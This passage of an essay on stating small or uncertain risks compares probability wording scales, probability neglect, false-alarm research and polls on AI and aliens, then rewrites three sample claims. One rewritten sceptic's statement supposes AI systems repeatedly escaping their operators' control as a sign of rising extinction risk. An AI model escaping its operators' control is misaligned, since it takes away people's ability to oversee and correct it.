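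In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same document as an attempt to play down the danger. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a routine problem because it wants to sound like a normal company. A business selling shares has reason to present its technology as both extraordinarily powerful and entirely manageable, so a critic who looks only for exaggeration will miss where it understates the risk.

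Some critics argue that attention to extinction risk serves the industry. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* claims that this attention draws regulators towards speculative future systems, and Jack Stilgoe of University College London says in Prospect that society then gives up on "governing the technology in front of us". Experiments have found little sign that it distracts the public in this way, though regulators may behave differently.

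### Attention and stigma in the search for aliens

Writers and film-makers can earn money from aliens without proving anything. Producers can make programmes for years about whether aliens built an ancient monument, but they have no mystery left once they explain how people built it. A politician who orders the release of UAP files gets attention whatever the files contain, and a studio selling a film like *Disclosure Day* benefits from the headlines.

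Scientists can gain too. Abraham Loeb published a bestselling book, *Extraterrestrial*, in 2021, arguing that 'Oumuamua may have been alien technology. He also leads the privately funded Galileo Project, which looks for alien artefacts. A scale on which odd objects merit closer study helps justify that work. This is a reason to check how he scored 3I/ATLAS, but the errors in the scoring don't depend on who did it.

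Ridicule, by contrast, can deprive research of funding and data. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled NASA's SETI programme a year after it started observing, and the senator who led the campaign against it mocked it as a hunt for Martians. SETI astronomers then relied heavily on private money, including the $100 million that the investor Yuri Milner promised for Breakthrough Listen in 2015. In 2023 a NASA-appointed panel on UAP reported that stigma discourages people from reporting sightings, which makes it harder to collect good data.

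The stigma can sustain itself. If careful pilots and scientists stay silent because they fear for their careers, enthusiasts supply most of the reports and most of the television guests. Sceptics then cite the poor quality of the reports as a reason to avoid the subject. The few good reports become harder to find, but their scarcity isn't evidence of aliens.

### What a stated interest should change

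A speaker's interest in a claim weakens their testimony when they would probably make the claim whether or not it were true. Suppose the head of a chip company would call AI risk exaggerated 90% of the time if the risk were small and 80% of the time if it were large. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of a small risk, so listeners should almost ignore it. People who assume that whatever a company says must be false make the mistake of treating the statement as evidence that the risk is large.

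The strength of evidence that others can check doesn't depend on who produced it. Breakthrough Listen existed to find aliens, and its researchers would have become famous if the signal BLC1 had come from Proxima Centauri. They published the pattern of related frequencies that pointed to interference, so other astronomers could examine it without having to trust their motives.

A company's interest matters differently when it chooses which evidence to release, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Outsiders can still rely on the released measurements to the extent that they can test them, but they also need to ask what the unreleased material might have changed.

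## Stating a small or uncertain chance so that people understand it

A writer with good evidence and nothing to gain can still mislead readers by calling an event "unlikely". Readers have their own ideas of what such words mean, and the writer rarely learns them.

### Words for probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate for the CIA, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official told Kent he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

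Kent published a scale for words that express probability in 1964. US intelligence agencies now follow one from a 2015 directive, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has its own.

| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence, 2015 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: above 99% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: above 66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: below 33% |
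| (no phrase) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: below 10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% |

American intelligence analysts call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while climate scientists call it "unlikely", because each group has its own list of phrases for ranges of probability. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) points out that such lists vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. Neither the analysts' list nor the climate scientists' list has separate words for one in 200 and one in a billion, although a precaution that is sensible at one in 200 may be absurd at one in a billion.

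To find out how well the climate panel's scale works, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered. The volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of numbers beside the word in every sentence. These were the median answers:

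| Phrase | What the panel means | Answer without numbers in the sentence | Answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Adding numbers reduced the share of answers outside the panel's range from 53% to 41%, a useful but modest improvement given that these people had the correct range in front of them. Awkward grammar probably doesn't explain the result. Some sentences were confusing, such as one stating that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, but Budescu and colleagues found no consistent difference between sentences that used the same phrase.

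*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people took the panel's phrases for probability to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding numbers to the phrases helped.

Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) raised the concern that this makes the public too doubtful about climate science, because "very likely" sounds weaker than scientists mean it to. With rare events, the same tendency exaggerates the danger. If a writer calls a one-in-1,000 chance "very unlikely", and readers respond as the Illinois volunteers did, half of them will think the chance is 33% or more.

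When Budescu and his colleagues also redefined the phrases to match ordinary usage, the share of readers' interpretations that agreed with the definitions rose from 26% to around 40%. This would help with everyday probabilities, but however "very unlikely" is defined, readers can't tell from the phrase whether the writer means one in 20 or one in a million.

People can also misjudge risks that are stated out of different totals. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people judged a disease that kills 1,286 people in every 10,000 to be more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 in every 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Writers who compare risks should therefore state them all out of the same total.

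### When people ignore the number

People may understand a probability and still give it little weight. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% took the money, but when students had only a 1% chance of getting whichever they chose, 65% preferred the kiss.

They also asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, or to avoid losing $20.

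| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99% chance is 99 times as large as a 1% chance. People paid 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance when they could lose money, but less than one and a half times as much when they could get a shock.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" and tested it by asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water (2002). After a plain description, the median was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for one in 100,000. When the description added that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks. The neglect was only partial, since the average payment still rose from $133 to $241, although a risk ten times as large would normally justify paying about ten times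 as much.

Human extinction and the arrival of aliens are so vivid that people may react almost as strongly to a 0.1% chance of either as to a 10% chance. Strong feelings may not be the only cause. Peter McGraw and colleagues argued in 2010 that people are also insensitive to probability when the prize is a dull object, because it is hard to multiply anything other than a sum of money by a chance. Doing the multiplication for the reader should help under either explanation. For example, the risk from Rees's asteroid averages a hundred deaths a year, which most people can compare with road deaths.

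### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of AI warnings often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. All of them then rated what AI could cause, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

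The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently change how people saw present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and in the larger third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. Every group in the third experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

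The results are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because Hoes and Gilardi measured responses immediately after a single reading. People can also rate every problem as serious, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. Their argument is about institutions, so the experiments don't contradict it.

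### Whether false alarms cost trust

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. They concluded that people who have heard too many false warnings stop taking shelter, the "cry wolf" effect, but they based this on casualty figures and had no data on how people responded to the warnings.

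JungKyu Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), however, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they would take shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Stated behaviour is a weak guide to real behaviour, so the survey doesn't refute the casualty figures. Driving-simulator studies have also had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some in which false alarms made drivers less responsive and others in which they made no difference.

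A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) is closer to the problem of stating a small chance. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference to how well they followed the advice. They followed it better, and made better decisions, when they were also given the probability of freezing.

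Someone who says "there is a 20% chance of frost" hasn't made a mistake when the night turns out mild. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends that volcano alerts likewise describe a raised risk instead of announcing an eruption.

Tornado research applies only partly to a singularity or first contact. People in Oklahoma see real tornadoes, so an accurate warning can restore trust lost through false alarms. Everyone who has announced a singularity or an alien visit so far has been wrong or unable to prove it, so no success has restored trust. But the weather service is a single institution with a record, while these announcements come from unconnected executives, bloggers and film-makers. A stranger's false alarm may make people trust a careful astronomer less, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

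False alarms can be worth having. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why the body often reacts to dangers that aren't there. A needless bout of anxiety or coughing does little harm, while failing to react to a real threat can be fatal. As with gritting roads, frequent alarms make sense only when responding to them does little harm.

### What the public already believes

Polls about aliens give very different results depending on the question.

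| Poll of Americans | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, June 2026 | UFO reports "might sometimes be the result of alien spacecrafts visiting Earth" | 51% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Aliens have definitely or probably visited Earth at some point | 47% |
| Gallup, July 2026 | "Some UFOs have been alien spacecraft visiting Earth from other planets or galaxies" | 37% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | UFOs are probably alien ships or life forms | 30% |
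| CBS News, June 2026 | There has already been contact with intelligent life from other planets | 21% |

A newspaper could use the same CBS News (2026) poll to report that a fifth of Americans believe aliens have made contact or that half believe aliens may have visited. CBS used the words "might sometimes" in its question about visits, so it asked only whether they were possible. Gallup (2026) asked whether visits had happened, and 14 percentage points fewer agreed. But 49% in both polls thought every sighting had an earthly cause. Almost all of the difference came from the 13% who told Gallup they had no opinion, an answer the CBS results don't include.

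Gallup's *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (2026) puts belief in alien craft at 33% in 2019, 41% in 2021 and 37% in 2026, while the share without an opinion nearly doubled. The government's release of UAP files seems to have changed some minds, although the files did not identify anything. In the CBS poll, 29% said the files made them more likely to believe in alien visits and 14% said less likely, but 59% had not seen any of the videos.

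In the YouGov poll of November 2025, 16% of people thought contact would definitely or probably happen within ten years. The figure was 31% among those who believed that aliens had already visited and 2% among those who didn't, so most people who expect contact soon believe that aliens have already visited.

Americans give early dates for advanced AI when the question is broad. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, 49% thought that "expert-level" AI would exist within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute's summary describes the first 49% as a majority. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in a 2018 survey the public already gave a 54% chance that machines would outdo the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years.

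The public predicted a later date than experts did when asked about a specific task. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The other polls surveyed different people, so the comparison with them is rough. But someone can easily think both that "expert-level AI" is two years away and that AI won't complete eight-hour software tasks until 2037, because "expert-level AI" isn't tied to a specific test.

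A speaker who says that machines will soon overtake people is addressing an audience that disagrees about whether they already have. In July 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same.

### A form for careful statements

These findings, together with the ways in which claims grow on their way to the public, suggest what a careful statement should contain.

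| Part | What to give | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What would happen, and the test that would settle it | People agree with "might sometimes" and a reporter writes "have" |
| Probability | A number, with a word if that helps | Readers take "very unlikely" to mean 33% |
| Dates | The period that the probability covers | People assume that a terrible event is close |
| Conditions | Anything the estimate takes for granted | A forecast that holds only if investment continues becomes a plain forecast |
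| Evidence | The main reasons, and how strong they are | A guess sounds like a measurement |
| Interest | What the speaker gains if people believe it | Listeners give testimony too much or too little weight |
| Revision | What would raise or lower the estimate | Nobody can tell when the speaker was wrong |

Experiments support the second part best. The other parts follow mainly from the errors described in earlier sections, and nobody has tested the whole form on readers. A speaker who can't defend a single number should give a range. If even the range would be guesswork, the speaker should say so, as Hinton does.

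The event, number and dates belong in the first sentence, because many people read only the headline. The other parts can follow. A scientist who is still checking a result should label it as unconfirmed, as the International Academy of Astronautics asks SETI teams to do.

### Three statements rewritten

According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk has said that there will "100%" be an AI system by 2030 that exceeds the intelligence of all human beings combined. He named no test, so nobody could settle the claim even in 2031. The careful version has to replace it with a smaller event that somebody can check:

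> The chance that AI will outperform nearly all professionals at desk work by 2030 is below 20% (1 in 5). Experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave roughly a 20% chance that most of them would agree by 2039 that such a system existed. Their estimate allows for governments or companies slowing development. It rests on judgement, because nothing like this has happened before, and the same experts have underestimated AI on some tests. Elon Musk, who predicts far more than this, has an AI business that needs investors. The chance would be higher if several generations of AI each sped up the development of the next, and lower if progress stalled for a year or two.

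The 20% is from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and does not assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Musk could put 100% in the first sentence instead, but he would then have to accept the test, and everyone could see in 2031 whether he was right.

The second claim is an invented headline of a familiar kind: "Alien probe? Visitor from another star scores 4 out of 10."

> The interstellar object 3I/ATLAS is almost certainly a comet, because many telescopes have detected it giving off gas and dust as comets do. Based on observations published by November 2026, there is roughly a 0.01% chance (1 in 10,000) that somebody built it. The object scores 4 on a scale devised by Abraham Loeb, who leads a privately funded search for alien artefacts. That score is a recommendation to keep observing the object, not a probability. A radio transmission from it, or a change of course that escaping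 gas couldn't cause, would sharply raise the chance that somebody built it.

The 0.01% is the revised Rio scale's figure for a confirmed observation with a common explanation, and most astronomers would probably choose a much lower figure. This claim needs no forecast period because the object is already either a comet or a machine, but the writer still has to give the date of the evidence.

The third statement is a dismissal. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead. The philosopher Huw Price objects in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the journal couldn't have had the expertise to set aside warnings from leading scientists. A sceptic could have written:

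> We put the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 at about 0.4% (4 in 1,000), the median figure from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. AI experts in the same tournament gave about 3%. We prefer the lower figure because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and we assume they will for decades. We publish research on AI's present harms and would like governments to fund more of it. We would raise our estimate if AI systems began to run their own supply chains, or repeatedly escaped their operators' control with the normal safeguards on.

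This statement is still sceptical, but a reader can now argue with it. At 0.4%, the average loss is more than 30 million deaths, so the sceptic can no longer treat the risk as imaginary and has to explain why the money would do more good elsewhere. The sceptic may well be able to explain that if nobody knows how to reduce the risk.

Price goes further than his argument allows when he suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. That rate is a chance per flight, and he doesn't specify a period for AI.

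### Whether only alarm works

Campaigners can object that nobody listens to a statement with seven parts, and that governments act only when people are frightened. The 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia supports this objection. A month earlier, geologists had released a map showing the town of Armero in the path of volcanic mudflows. Officials didn't evacuate the town in time, and more than 20,000 people died. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

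But frightening words often fail too. Six months before the *Challenger* disaster, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against it for hours and lost. When managers asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman found afterwards that NASA's managers had aimed for one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers he questioned put the risk at about one in 100. If the people deciding had seen both numbers, they would at least have had to explain the difference.

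In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction from AI have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaign and communications organisations, and concern reported in a survey may not lead to political action. But campaigners have good reason to want frightening messages to work, which makes their finding that other messages raise more concern somewhat more credible.

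Careful wording also needn't be dull. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It frightened many people, and within months politicians were discussing the risk in Downing Street and the European Parliament. It is a warning of a credible risk, with no date and no claim that extinction is likely or imminent, though it would have been better with a probability. The studies of university press releases also suggest that caveats don't put journalists off.

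The officials in Colombia had no agreement on how much danger justified moving people. The asteroid network had decided how much risk called for action years before anyone discovered 2024 YR4, so astronomers could publish an impact probability that would probably fall to zero, and space agencies took it seriously without anyone having to exaggerate. Governments could set similar thresholds for AI, for example by deciding now what they would require of a company whose systems had twice in a row cut the time needed to build a better successor.
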